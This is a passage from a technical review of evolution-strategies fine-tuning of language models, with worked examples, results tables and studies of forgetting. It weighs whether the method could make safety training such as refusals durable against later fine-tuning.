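These results have some weaknesses. Unlike Lehman and colleagues, Lee and Yoon didn't compare policies that earned equal normal reward. On HalfCheetah without action noise, PPO with SAM earned 6,523 and plain PPO earned 4,758, so SAM may have improved robustness only by producing better policies overall. The gains also depended on the size of SAM's perturbation. On Hopper, a radius of 0.005 gave little benefit, 0.01 worked well and 0.05 made training unstable. Lee and Yoon repeated the experiments with TRPO in an appendix,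 but the results for plain TRPO with changed mass and friction are identical to those for PPO in every digit. This looks like a copying error, so only the action-noise results for TRPO count as a replication.

Lee and Yoon also offer a proof that flatness implies robustness to disturbed actions. It assumes a policy that draws each action from a Gaussian distribution with fixed spread. A small change ε in the weights shifts the average action by about Jε, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the average action with respect to the weights. This shift has the same effect as adding a disturbance of that size to the action. If the reward stays the same for every weight change up to length E, it must also stay the same for the action disturbances those changes produce, which are at most about ‖J‖E long.

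The argument covers only disturbances that some small change in the weights could produce. A later version of the proof, in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), states a further assumption that J has full row rank, meaning that weight changes can shift the action in any direction. Even then, one weight change shifts the actions in all situations together, while a disturbance such as a gust of wind may affect the action at only one moment. For changes in the environment, such as mass or friction, Lee and Yoon give only an informal argument, so the evidence comes mostly from experiments.

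*Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, 2026) extended the approach to language models by adding SAM to Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each answer against others to the same prompt. The goal was more varied correct answers, not durability.

### Survival of the flattest

Biologists studied the same trade-off before machine learning researchers did. In a 2001 experiment, a team including Claus Wilke used digital organisms, which are small computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. The team started from 40 ancestors and evolved two populations from each, one with a mutation rate four times as high as the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the organism that came to dominate at the low rate copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart from the high rate. When the team had the two organisms in each of these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates,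 the slower one always won once the rate was high enough.

Caltech described this as a contest between a high, narrow peak and a lower, broader one. The team called the effect "survival of the flattest." Which organism wins depends on the mutation rate. Suppose the fast organism makes 1.5 copies for each one the slow organism makes, but 60% of its mutations kill its offspring, compared with 20% for the slow one. If mutations occur independently and average U per copy, the fraction of offspring that survive is e^(−0.6U) for the fast organism and e^(−0.2U) for the slow one. The slow organism wins when U is greater than ln(1.5)/0.4, or about 1. U has the same role as σ in ES.

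The experiment is stronger than the humanoid test in one respect, because the team varied the amount of noise and saw the ranking reverse. But like the humanoid test, it measured robustness only to random changes.

### Adapting to a new goal

Biologists have also asked whether organisms that are robust to mutation evolve new traits more slowly. This question is more relevant to fine-tuning, and the evidence is mixed.

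In *Robustness and evolvability*, Wagner (2007) studied RNA molecules of 30 letters, whose sequence determines the shape they fold into. Each sequence has 90 neighbors that differ from it by one letter. A sequence is robust if many of its neighbors fold into the same shape, and evolvable if its neighbors fold into many different new shapes. For individual sequences, robustness and evolvability were negatively correlated (−0.64), as expected, because the more neighbors keep the same shape, the fewer are left to fold into new ones.

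For shapes, however, the correlation was positive, at 0.55. Many sequences fold into each robust shape, and single-letter changes connect many of them. A population can spread through this network without losing the shape, and different new shapes are one change away from different parts of the network. Part of the correlation arises because Wagner's estimate of a shape's evolvability included a factor for how common the shape is, and common shapes tend to be robust. Wagner also found that robustness made no difference to how easily a blind random walk could reach one particular target shape.

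Elena and Sanjuán (2008), in *The effect of genetic robustness on evolvability in digital organisms*, ran something like the retraining test that Lehman and colleagues left out. They evolved 62 digital organisms that could perform the same four logic tasks, and chose the most robust and the most fragile. Mutations harmed the robust one 57% of the time and the fragile one 89% of the time. Elena and Sanjuán then started 50 populations from each in an environment that also rewarded four new tasks.

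At a rate of 0.3 mutations per genome, the fragile organism's descendants adapted better for the first 500 updates (the program's unit of time), and the robust organism's did better after that. At a tenth of that rate, the fragile organism's lead lasted until about update 6,500. When the environment rewarded 73 new tasks instead of four, the results were less clear, and at low mutation rates the fragile organism's descendants were still ahead after 50,000 updates. Across all 62 organisms, robustness correlated only weakly with better long-term adaptation to the four new tasks, with correlations no higher than about 0.26.

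The robustness itself also declined. After 1,000 updates at the rate of 0.3, the robust organism's descendants had become 24% less robust and the fragile organism's descendants 20% more robust, although a clear difference remained. If something similar happens in neural networks, a plateau found by ES could gradually lose its protective effect during later training that doesn't reward robustness.

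Elena and Sanjuán suggest that robustness slows early adaptation because selection removes mildly harmful mutations less efficiently, and these hold back useful mutations in the same genome. Gradient descent has no obvious counterpart to this, so the early delay may not carry over to fine-tuning. The environment also kept rewarding the original four tasks, so the experiment measured how fast organisms learned something new rather than how fast they lost existing abilities.

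Experiments with viruses also disagree. *Robustness promotes evolvability of thermotolerance in an RNA virus* (McBride, Ogbunugafor and Turner, 2008) found that populations descended from robust strains of the virus φ6 evolved greater resistance to heat than those descended from brittle strains. But *Adaptation of turnip mosaic potyvirus to a specific niche* cites an experiment on another virus in which greater robustness was associated with slower short-term adaptation.

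### Why fine-tuning resembles selection

Random noise in the weights is like undirected mutation, while fine-tuning is more like selection because it favors changes that serve a new goal. Fine-tuning is also more efficient than natural selection because backpropagation calculates a useful direction instead of relying on random changes.

In a network with many weights, random noise has a much greater total length than its movement in any one direction. In the humanoid test, noise with σ = 0.02 in each of 167,000 weights had a total length of about 8.2, but it typically moved the weights by only about 0.02 in any one direction chosen in advance. The ratio between these lengths is the square root of the number of weights, or about 400 for the humanoid and 90,000 for a language model with eight billion weights. A gradient step of length 0.02 would move the humanoid's weights just as far in the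 direction that matters most for the new goal. A network can therefore withstand a lot of random noise and still change its behavior after a short step in a well-chosen direction.

A broad plateau might even make fine-tuning easier. Training could move far across the plateau without damaging the network's general abilities and find a route to the new behavior, much as a population spreads among RNA sequences with the same shape. The comparison is loose, because a fine-tuning run follows one path while a population explores many, but it is a reason not to assume that robust weights are hard to retrain.

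The fine-tuning loss can also change where a measured behavior stays constant. Suppose a model's chance of giving a particular harmful answer rises from one in a million to one in a thousand. A test with a few hundred requests would probably show no change in refusals. But the loss on that answer, the negative logarithm of its probability, would fall by half, from 13.8 to 6.9. Gradient descent can therefore keep reducing the loss while the refusal rate stays level.

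## How do evolution strategies fine-tune a language model?

Qiu and colleagues use a simplified version of the method Salimans and colleagues used on Atari games. It starts from a trained chat model, makes copies with every weight perturbed, and needs only a score for each copy's answers. One round has six steps.

1. Choose 30 random seeds, one for each copy. A seed makes a random number generator produce the same sequence every time, so the program can store 30 seeds instead of 30 sets of billions of noise values.
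2. Generate one copy's noise from its seed and add it to the model's weights, layer by layer, with σ = 0.001.
3. Have this copy answer a batch of problems, and average its rewards. It uses greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token (a word or part of a word).
4. Generate the same noise again, subtract it to restore the original weights, and repeat for the next copy.
5. Subtract the mean of the 30 rewards from each one and divide by their standard deviation. The results are called z-scores.
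6. Multiply each copy's noise by its z-score, average over the copies, and add 0.0005 times that average to the weights.

In symbols, the update is

θ ← θ + (α/N) Σ Zᵢεᵢ,

where N is the number of copies, Zᵢ is the z-score of copy i, εᵢ is its noise before scaling by σ, and α is the step size. The gradient formula for the smoothed objective also divides by σ, but Qiu and colleagues absorbed that factor into α. They left out common refinements, such as ranking the rewards and testing noise in both directions, to see how well the basic method works.

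Training uses greedy decoding, so it scores only the model's most likely answer. Deployed models usually sample their answers with some randomness, so a developer who trained refusals this way would have to check that the model still refuses when its answers are sampled.

### A worked update

Suppose there are four copies instead of 30, and consider a single weight with a value of 0.0200. Each copy's reward is the share of problems it solves.

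| Copy | Reward | Z-score | Noise for this weight (ε) | Weight in the copy | Z-score × noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 1.18 | 0.8 | 0.0208 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 32% | 0.39 | −0.5 | 0.0195 | −0.20 |
| 3 | 30% | 0 | 1.1 | 0.0211 | 0 |
| 4 | 22% | −1.57 | −0.6 | 0.0194 | 0.94 |

The mean reward is 30% and the standard deviation is 5.1 points. The last column averages 0.42, so the weight rises by 0.0005 × 0.42, or about 0.0002, to 0.0202. The best copy's higher value for this weight and the worst copy's lower value both contribute to the increase. ES does the same calculation for every other weight, using the same four z-scores.

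This calculation does not use the unperturbed model's score, so the update would be the same whether that model solved 25% or 50% of the problems.

The size of the differences between scores doesn't affect how far the weights move either. If the copies had solved 30.6%, 30.2%, 30.0% and 29.2%, their z-scores would be identical and the weights would move just as far, even though differences that small could easily be luck. With 30 copies, a typical weight moves by about 0.00009 per round (α divided by √30), however much there is left to learn. A developer using ES to train refusals would need to stop or shrink the steps once nearly all copies refuse, because further rounds would keep moving the weights.

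### Results against reinforcement learning

The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 17 from 49, 41 and 73 with 49 − (73 − 41). Qiu and colleagues used the same ES settings for all seven models. For the reinforcement learning methods, they tuned the learning rate and one other setting separately for each model. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved. The GRPO column gives the best result from several implementations, including a variant called Dr. GRPO.

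| Model | Before training | PPO | Best GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1 | 0.3 | 13.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7 | 14.2 | 31.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 20.1 | 43.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 57.5 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 11.2 | 14.9 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 3.2 | 35.3 | 47.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

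ES scored highest in every comparison, beating the best alternative by 0.9 to 16.7 points. However, reinforcement learning results depend heavily on the implementation. On the smallest model, one version of GRPO solved at most 0.5% of puzzles and another solved 13.0%, a much larger gap than the one between the best version and ES. Further tuning might narrow the remaining gaps.

On standard math benchmarks, ES roughly matched three published models trained with reinforcement learning. This comparison is looser because one of those models used different training data, and Qiu and colleagues chose which ES checkpoints to report partly by their benchmark scores. ES also raised a 14-billion-weight model's score on ARC-AGI, a set of visual pattern puzzles, from 0.2% to 29.5%.

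These results show that ES can teach a language model new skills, so it is at least a candidate for safety training. They don't measure how long the skills last.

### How can 30 copies steer billions of weights?

With so few copies, almost all of each update is noise. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) calculated in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* that a model with seven billion weights moves about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for each unit it moves in the direction of improvement. This figure is the square root of the ratio of the number of weights to the number of copies.

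One explanation is that the reward depends on few directions. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found that adjusting a small number of well-chosen combinations of weights can work as well as adjusting all of them. If the reward depended on only 100 directions, the noise within them would be only about 1.8 times as large as the useful movement (the square root of 99/30), and noise in the billions of other directions would be harmless.

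*The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea for ES. It proposes that the reward curves strongly along a few "stiff" directions and hardly at all along the rest, and that the number of stiff directions doesn't grow with model size. Many different noise vectors would then improve the reward, because they only need to point the right way along the few stiff directions.

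To test this, Liang and colleagues measured how much the best of N noisy copies improved on the original, using Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on three sets of questions. The gains leveled off at 30 to 40 copies for every model size, provided σ was small enough. This is weak evidence on its own, since the best of N random draws always improves more slowly as N grows, as they acknowledge. The fact that larger models didn't need more copies is stronger evidence. But they never measured the curvature directly, so the stiff directions remain an inference.

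Their theory also explains why the reward in these runs often rises, peaks and then falls. Training quickly makes the gains available along the stiff directions, while random movement along the nearly flat ones slowly adds up until it lowers the reward more than further training raises it. GRPO runs showed a similar pattern, so the problem isn't unique to ES. Liang and colleagues suggest stopping early or reducing the noise over time.

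Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, provide evidence that good copies are common near large models. They added noise with σ = 0.001 to Qwen2.5 models and found that the share of copies that beat the original grew steadily with model size. Instead of training, they generated thousands of random copies, kept the best 50 and had them vote on each answer. This was competitive with PPO, GRPO and ES, although some of the gain came from better formatting rather than better reasoning. The copies that improved most on one task tended to get worse at others. Gan and Isola didn't test whether refusals also got worse.

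These findings suggest that ES works by finding good copies and moving toward them. Dailey and colleagues dispute this because they found that ES can keep improving a model even when none of its copies are good.

### Comparing the noise with the weights

Noise with σ = 0.001 changes a typical weight in Qwen2.5-7B by roughly 6%. The model passes lists of 3,584 numbers between its layers, and a matrix with 3,584 inputs keeps its output on the same scale as its input if its weights have a typical size of 1/√3,584, or about 0.017. Trained weights vary a good deal around such a figure, so the 6% is only a rough estimate. Each change is small, but the noise changes all seven billion weights at once, so its total length is about 84, compared with only about 7.6 for one training step.

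Like ES, MeZO, a zeroth-order method that Malladi and colleagues introduced in 2023, normally uses a perturbation scale of about 0.001. It applies the two-sided formula to a single noise vector per step. Qiu and colleagues note that MeZO greatly reduced memory use but performed no better than other methods. ES averages many more directions per step and usually scores complete answers, but both methods smooth the objective over a similar distance. If noise of this size were enough to make behavior durable, the behavior of models trained with MeZO should be durable too.

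### Better models from worse copies

Dailey and colleagues, six of whom helped develop the original method, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for 500 rounds on small Sudoku puzzles and separately on Countdown. They used the standard settings and scored every copy on all 800 training problems in each round. They also tracked the unperturbed model, which they call the parent.

At first, a good share of the copies beat the parent. Partway through training, that share fell to or near zero, yet the parent kept improving for most of the remaining rounds. The same happened with another language model, OLMo 2 7B, and with a 60,000-weight network trained to recognize handwritten digits. The effect was stronger when each round used more problems.

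Their explanation has three parts. The first is that noise becomes harmful as the model improves. Dailey and colleagues saved the model every 100 rounds and perturbed each saved version with 300 noise vectors at scales from 0.0001 to 0.002. Before training, noise barely changed the average reward, though it made the rewards of individual copies vary more. After 100 rounds, larger noise consistently lowered the average reward, and the drop was greater after 500 rounds. On Sudoku, copies with σ = 0.001 scored several standard deviations below the parent model.

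Second, copies that score worse than the parent can still be used to find good directions. Random noise vectors in a space with billions of dimensions have almost exactly the same length, and for seven billion weights their lengths typically differ by less than 0.001%. If noise of that length lowers every copy's reward by about 10 points, subtracting the mean reward removes the shared loss and leaves the differences between copies. Dailey and colleagues checked this by testing the same noise vectors at several scales. Vectors that did relatively well at large scales also tended to do relatively well at small ones, where some copies beat the parent.

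The third part is averaging the 30 copies' noise vectors, weighted by z-score. Each vector contains a little useful movement and a lot of irrelevant movement. Averaging preserves the useful part, while the irrelevant parts mostly cancel out. To test how much averaging helps, Dailey and colleagues replaced the average with the single best of the 30 vectors, shrunk to the size of a normal update. The model still improved, but clearly less than with the full average.

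They combined these parts in a mathematical model that treats the reward as a quadratic function. Let Q be the downward curvature, which is the Hessian H with its sign reversed. The main terms for the average change in the parent's reward in one round are

E[Δf] ≈ αρ‖∇f‖ − (α²/2N) Tr Q.

The first term is the gain from moving uphill. It depends on the steepness of the slope, ‖∇f‖, and on ρ, the correlation between the copies' rewards and how far uphill their noise took them. The second term is the reward lost to irrelevant movement. The average copy also loses reward this way, but its loss, (σ²/2) Tr Q, is 120 times as large at the standard settings because its noise is larger than the update. If the average copy scores 10 points below the parent, the irrelevant movement in the update lowers the parent's score by less than a tenth of a point, and even a modest gain from moving uphill outweighs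 that.

The formula also offers a different reason why 30 copies are enough. Adding copies reduces the second term but doesn't increase the first, so it stops helping once the second term is small. In tests on Sudoku, the average improvement per update leveled off at around 30 copies, although the update kept getting smaller with larger populations. This explanation can hold even if no copy beats the parent, but only if most random movement is nearly harmless. It is therefore compatible with a landscape that curves in relatively few directions, although it contradicts the idea that ES depends on finding good copies.

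With smaller noise (σ = 0.0001 or 0.00025), more copies beat the parent, but the model learned much more slowly. This is because accuracy jumps erratically over very short distances in weight space. These jumps obscure the slope when the noise is small, and curvature obscures it when the noise is very large. In the mathematical model, the best compromise satisfies σ⁴ = 2s²/Tr(Q²), where s is the standard deviation of the jumps. At that σ, if the slope explains little of the variation in reward, the average copy falls about √r/2 standard deviations below the parent, where r is roughly the number of directions with substantial curvature. With 100 such directions, that is five standard deviations. Copies that all do worse than the parent can therefore be a sign that the noise is well chosen for learning.

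### Sensitivity to the training noise

These measurements also help show whether smoothing has an effect at σ = 0.001. The copies' average reward estimates the smoothed objective J, and the parent's reward is f. The two were nearly equal before training, so smoothing made little difference to the average. By round 100 they had diverged, which means the noise was by then large enough for J to penalize curvature noticeably.

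But the penalty didn't keep the model on a plateau, because the gap between f and J grew during training. The model became more sensitive to the noise it was trained with. Part of the growth is unsurprising, since a model that can't solve Sudoku has a score that can't drop much when its weights change. That explanation works less well for Countdown, where the same model solved 31.2% of puzzles before training in Qiu and colleagues' tests.

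These findings are consistent with the theory of smoothing, because ES raises the average reward of the copies, and that average can rise while the parent's reward rises faster. The quadratic model explains the progress of ES without any preference for flat regions. The model's curvature is the same everywhere, so smoothing lowers the reward by the same amount at every setting of the weights, and J and f have the same best point. A preference for flatter weights can arise only where curvature varies, and Dailey and colleagues didn't test whether ES exploits such variation.

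Qiu and colleagues had argued that models trained with ES are more robust to noise in their weights, and therefore less vulnerable to adversarial attacks and later fine-tuning. They cited earlier work in support but didn't test these claims on their own models. The Sudoku result undermines the first claim. The model's noisy copies all did worse than the model itself, so ES doesn't guarantee robustness even to the noise used in training, let alone to fine-tuning.

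This isn't enough to conclude that ES produces fragile models. Dailey and colleagues didn't apply the same noise to a GRPO-trained model with the same accuracy, which might have lost more accuracy. A gap of several standard deviations may also be only a few percentage points, because copies with noise of equal length tend to have similar scores. And Sudoku requires an exact answer, so noise may disrupt it more easily than a refusal, which can be worded in many ways.

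### Variants that reduce the cost

ES is practical enough for safety training. It can use any numerical score, including one that rewards refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. It saves memory by not using backpropagation, and machines working in parallel only have to exchange seeds and rewards. Most of the compute goes to generating answers. In the Sudoku run, 30 copies answered 800 problems in each of 500 rounds, or 12 million answers in total. A program can check a Sudoku with almost no compute, but judging refusals usually takes another language model, which would have to make 12 million judgments in a safety run of that size. Smaller batches would require fewer judgments but make the rewards noisier.

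Some variants use fewer computing resources by searching a smaller space. *ESSA* (Korotyshova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) first trains low-rank adapters with gradient descent on example answers. It then factors each adapter matrix into two fixed sets of directions and a short list of singular values, which determine how strongly the matrix acts along each direction. ES adjusts only the singular values, about 1,800 numbers for Qwen2.5-7B in one setup.

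ESSA solved 86.7% of grade-school math problems, compared with 82.3% for GRPO on adapters and 87.0% for GRPO on all the weights. On a test of instruction following, ESSA scored 55.5%, ahead of GRPO on adapters (48.3%) but well behind GRPO on all the weights (69.2%). ESSA doesn't backpropagate during this stage, so it can round the weights to four bits and tune a 72-billion-weight model on a single GPU. Korotyshova and colleagues also applied it to a dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers, so ES-based training aimed at safety already exists.

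However, there is little theoretical reason to expect ESSA to instill durable behavior. It perturbs only those few thousand numbers, so its smoothed objective leaves out curvature in almost every direction that later fine-tuning could move the model. It also uses CMA-ES, a form of ES whose noise can shrink during training until the smoothing disappears.

EGGROLL, the method in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025), still adds noise to whole weight matrices but needs less computation. It draws two thin random matrices A and B, with r columns each, and uses ABᵀ/√r as the noise instead of drawing a separate random number for every entry. For a matrix of 3,584 by 3,584 weights and r = 1, this takes 7,168 random numbers instead of 12.8 million. *Gradient-Free Training of Spiking Neural Networks via Low-Rank Evolution Strategies* (2026) explains that dividing by √r keeps the variance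 of every noise entry at 1, so σ means the same thing for any r.

The entries of this noise are uncorrelated, though not independent, if A and B have independent entries with mean zero. The trace formula requires only that they be uncorrelated, so for small σ EGGROLL penalizes the same total curvature as ordinary ES. With larger noise the two can differ, because each copy moves each matrix along only a few directions. The combined update can still change a matrix in every direction if the number of copies times r is at least the matrix's smaller dimension, as it was in all of EGGROLL's main experiments. For the matrix above, that would take 3,584 copies with r = 1. With the 30 copies that Qiu and colleagues used, each round could change it along at most 30 directions, although later rounds would add others.

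## Does a model tuned by evolution strategies keep its earlier training?

When a developer uses ES to teach a model a new task, the smoothed objective doesn't protect refusals that the reward ignores. Whether the model still refuses afterward depends on what ES does to the rest of the network. Four studies from 2026 measured how much models forget of other abilities, such as common sense and general knowledge, and their results conflict.

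### The first report of forgetting

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues raised the problem in January 2026 in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, later published as *Evolutionary Strategies at Scale lead to Catastrophic Forgetting*. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on Countdown and three sets of math problems, using 200 examples of each and the standard ES settings. ES finished within about four points of GRPO in seven of the eight comparisons. In the eighth, Llama on Countdown, ES reached 15.2% and GRPO 37.6%. Qiu and colleagues had reported a similar ES score for that model but a much lower GRPO score.

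To measure forgetting, Abdi and colleagues trained the Qwen model on Countdown and regularly tested it on HellaSwag, which asks a model to pick the most plausible continuation of a short passage. Under ES, Countdown accuracy was close to its maximum after about 200 rounds. HellaSwag accuracy kept falling after that and ended roughly 10% below its best level, whereas it stayed steady under GRPO.

After 500 rounds, ES had also moved the weights about 1,000 times as far as GRPO had. GRPO left about 95% of the weights within a millionth of their original values, while ES changed nearly all of them. Abdi and colleagues blame these large, dense changes for the forgetting.

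The evidence for this was thin. It came from one model, one training task and one test of earlier ability. GRPO also had an advantage because its objective, unlike that of ES, included a small penalty for moving the model's outputs away from the original model's.

### Four tasks in a row

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, removed the penalty from GRPO and trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on four tasks in sequence: Countdown, math problems, chemistry questions and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage. Each task had 200 training examples, and ES used σ = 0.0015 and α = 0.00075. When they trained a separate model for each task, 300 rounds of ES beat GRPO on all four by 1.5 to 5.2 points but used about 11 times as much compute.

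When one model learned all four tasks in turn, 300 rounds per task caused sharp drops on the earlier ones. Hoy and colleagues describe ES with 100 rounds per task as comparatively stable, but it still caused more forgetting than GRPO. Over three runs, average Countdown accuracy under ES fell from 74.5% just after the Countdown stage to 64.9% at the end of the sequence, while under GRPO it rose from 69.2% to 70.5%. In a single run with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, accuracy fell from 37.4% to 20.3% under ES and rose from 37.8% to 40.3% under GRPO.

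The model learned the Countdown skill through ES, so the fading of that skill is also weak evidence against the idea that ES installs durable behavior. But the later training also used ES, and the skill may have faded only because of that.

Hoy and colleagues also used two tests unrelated to the training. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, accuracy under ES fell at every stage, from 77.5% to 73.8%, while GRPO ended at 78.3%. On IFEval, which checks whether answers obey explicit instructions such as length limits, ES raised the score from 79.7% to 81.9%, while GRPO lowered it to 78.4%.

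### Why the weights drift so far

Hoy and colleagues explain the long distances as a random walk. Suppose that moving the weights in a certain direction has no effect on the reward. In each round, ES still moves them in that direction by

(α/N) Σ Zᵢεᵢ,

where εᵢ is now the part of copy i's noise that lies in that direction. The reward doesn't depend on this noise, so the z-scores are independent of it and the sum averages zero. Its variance is the sum of the squared z-scores, which is always N, because each z-score is already divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. The variance of one step is therefore α²N/N², or α²/N. Steps in different rounds are independent, so their variances add up. After T rounds, the expected squared distance over d such directions is

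E‖θ_T − θ₀‖² = α²Td/N.

A few directions do affect the reward, but they are so few among billions that d is practically the number of weights.

The formula has no adjustable parameters, but its predictions closely match the measured distances. For Qwen3-4B, which has about 4.02 billion weights, it predicts a distance of 86.8 after 100 rounds and 173.7 after 400. Hoy and colleagues measured 87.3 and 173.0. The main exceptions were the small sets of weights that rescale signals between layers. Many of these moved quickly at first and then stopped, which suggests that the reward constrains them.

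Gradient descent doesn't drift this way, because the gradient is zero in any direction that doesn't affect the loss. GRPO moved the same model a distance of only 1.00 after the first task and 1.84 after all four.

Over T rounds with N copies each, ES drift typically changes each weight by α√(T/N). Both studies used 30 copies and set α to half of σ, the size of the noise ES adds to each copy. The drift therefore reaches σ after 120 rounds, and from then on the trained model has accumulated at least as much random noise as a single copy receives. ES selects for weights that perform the new task despite such noise, but changes that don't affect Countdown may well affect general knowledge or refusals.

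The formula also suggests ways to reduce the drift. Using four times as many copies halves it. Halving α and doubling the number of rounds cuts the drift by about 30% while keeping the useful movement, which is proportional to αT, about the same.

### Different solutions in the same basin

After the first task, the updates from ES and GRPO were almost perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was about 0.0001. Hoy and colleagues attribute this to drift, proposing that both methods make a similar useful change and ES adds a large random one.

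That can't be the whole explanation. If the ES update consisted of GRPO's entire update plus perpendicular drift, the cosine would be 1.00/87.3, or about 0.011, which is a hundred times the measured value. Either the two methods reached similar accuracy through mostly different changes, or GRPO's update also contains a lot of movement the task doesn't need.

Even so, Hoy and colleagues found no barrier between the two solutions. They tested models a quarter, half and three quarters of the way along the straight line from one to the other, and accuracy on the trained tasks stayed close to or above what the endpoints would suggest. This property, linear mode connectivity, isn't guaranteed and has failed in unlearning experiments. Here it suggests that ES didn't reach a broader basin separate from GRPO's, but the test can't show whether ES ended nearer the middle of the basin they share.

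Hoy and colleagues then started from the original model and moved it different distances along each method's update. In GRPO's direction, accuracy on the trained task rose quickly and fell again soon after the point where training had stopped. In the ES direction, it changed slowly over a much longer distance. This low curvature is poor evidence that ES found unusually robust weights. Smoothing should favor flatness, but most random directions in such a large space are nearly flat too. On MMLU and IFEval, moving along the ES direction lowered scores about as fast as moving in random directions, and more slowly than moving the same distance in GRPO's direction.

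### Large changes without forgetting

Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* that such large movements don't have to cause forgetting. They trained three models on GSM8K and a fourth on DeepScaleR, a larger set of harder math problems. ES left the weights 40.7 to 44.1 times as far from their original values as GRPO did.

The models nevertheless kept most of their other abilities. Averaged over five tasks outside the training data, accuracy in the three GSM8K models changed by 0.0, +1.4 and −0.5 points under ES. GRPO did slightly better, with gains of 0.7 to 2.3 points. But when the models had 32 attempts at each question, the share of questions they solved at least once rose under ES and fell under GRPO in all three models. In the DeepScaleR model, average accuracy on four tasks other than math rose from 42.9% to 44.0% under ES and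 to 45.6% under GRPO.

Ba and colleagues also investigated which part of the ES update produced the gain on the trained task. They restored the original values of the changed weights that had moved least, then tested the model again. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, on GSM8K for the first three models and on another set of math problems for the last.

| Model | Before training | Full ES update | Smallest 78–79% of changes undone | Smallest 92–93% undone |
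|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 70.3 | 73.4 | 73.0 | 72.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 77.7 | 81.7 | 81.6 | 78.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.8 | 91.0 | 91.5 | 91.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 80.9 | 82.8 | 83.0 | 82.2 |

In the three models that improved, keeping only about the largest fifth of the changes preserved nearly all the gain. Qwen2.5-7B had no gain to preserve. Ba and colleagues conclude that only a sparse subset of the changes matters, which would explain how a model can move so far without losing much of its earlier training.

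However, the largest fifth of the changes still accounts for most of the update, about 70% of the squared distance in Qwen2.5-1.5B. A pure random walk would give nearly the same figure, about two thirds, because its changes would follow a bell curve and the few large ones would make up most of the sum. So the large changes may not be special. A useful comparison would be to keep a random fifth of the changes instead. The experiment also measured only the trained task, so it doesn't show whether the small changes affect anything else.

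### Reconciling the results

Ba and colleagues suggest that the forgetting reported by Abdi and colleagues was overfitting to a training set of 200 examples. Ba and colleagues also used a smaller step size, with an α of 0.00025, which is half that of Abdi and colleagues and a third that of Hoy and colleagues. The table shows the result of the random-walk formula for each run. For the runs by Ba and colleagues, the number of rounds is an estimate based on the size of the datasets.

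| Training | Rounds | Typical drift per weight | Change in earlier abilities under ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ba and colleagues, GSM8K | About 230 | 0.0007 | −0.5 to +1.4 points on five tasks |
| Ba and colleagues, DeepScaleR | About 630 | 0.0011 | +1.1 points on four tasks |
| Hoy and colleagues, first task | 100 | 0.0014 | −0.5 points on MMLU |
| Abdi and colleagues, Countdown | 500 | 0.0020 | About −10% on HellaSwag |
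| Hoy and colleagues, four tasks | 400 | 0.0027 | −3.7 points on MMLU |
| Hoy and colleagues, four tasks | 1,200 | 0.0047 | Sharp drops on earlier tasks |

Forgetting appears mainly in the runs with more drift. The studies used different models and tests, so the rows don't form a single curve, but given this pattern, the three sets of results look compatible. σ alone doesn't explain the difference, since Ba and colleagues and Hoy and colleagues both used 0.0015.

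Schweighofer, Hayes and colleagues (2026), several of whom had helped develop the original method, tested the role of drift more directly in *Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on Countdown with different numbers of copies, three times each, and measured accuracy on six other tasks. Average accuracy on those tasks fell by 5.2 points with 30 copies and by 0.6 with 128, and rose by 0.3 with 256. The model learned Countdown slightly better with more copies, so the reduced forgetting didn't come from learning less.

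Using more copies takes more compute, so Schweighofer and colleagues also tried a less demanding remedy, anchored weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly back toward its original value after each ES update. Changes that matter for the reward can persist because ES keeps reinforcing them, but random drift can't keep building up. With 30 copies, this reduced the average loss from 5.2 points to about 1 point. The gain on Countdown shrank only from 45.3 points to about 44, and training took 1–2% longer.

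Forgetting also seems to depend on the training task, which random drift alone wouldn't explain. With the standard 30 copies, Schweighofer and colleagues saw pronounced forgetting after training on Countdown but not, on average, after training on GSM8K or on logic problems from the ProofWriter dataset. All three training sets had 200 examples, so a small training set isn't enough to cause forgetting. Perhaps learning Countdown changes the model in ways that harm other abilities, or perhaps the difference is partly luck, since the average loss of 5.2 points had a standard deviation of 4.7 across the three runs.

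Lost abilities can also return. In one run, HellaSwag accuracy fell by 8 points over the first 300 rounds and then recovered completely, which is why Schweighofer and colleagues prefer to call the effect drift rather than forgetting. A developer can't count on a recovery, because HellaSwag accuracy was still down 8.2 points on average at the end of training. Training with GRPO on ProofWriter also caused a large drop in GSM8K accuracy. Across several models and tasks, the median change in earlier abilities was −2.5 points for ES and +0.3 for GRPO, and both methods produced large gains and losses in some cases.

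### Weight distance or KL divergence?

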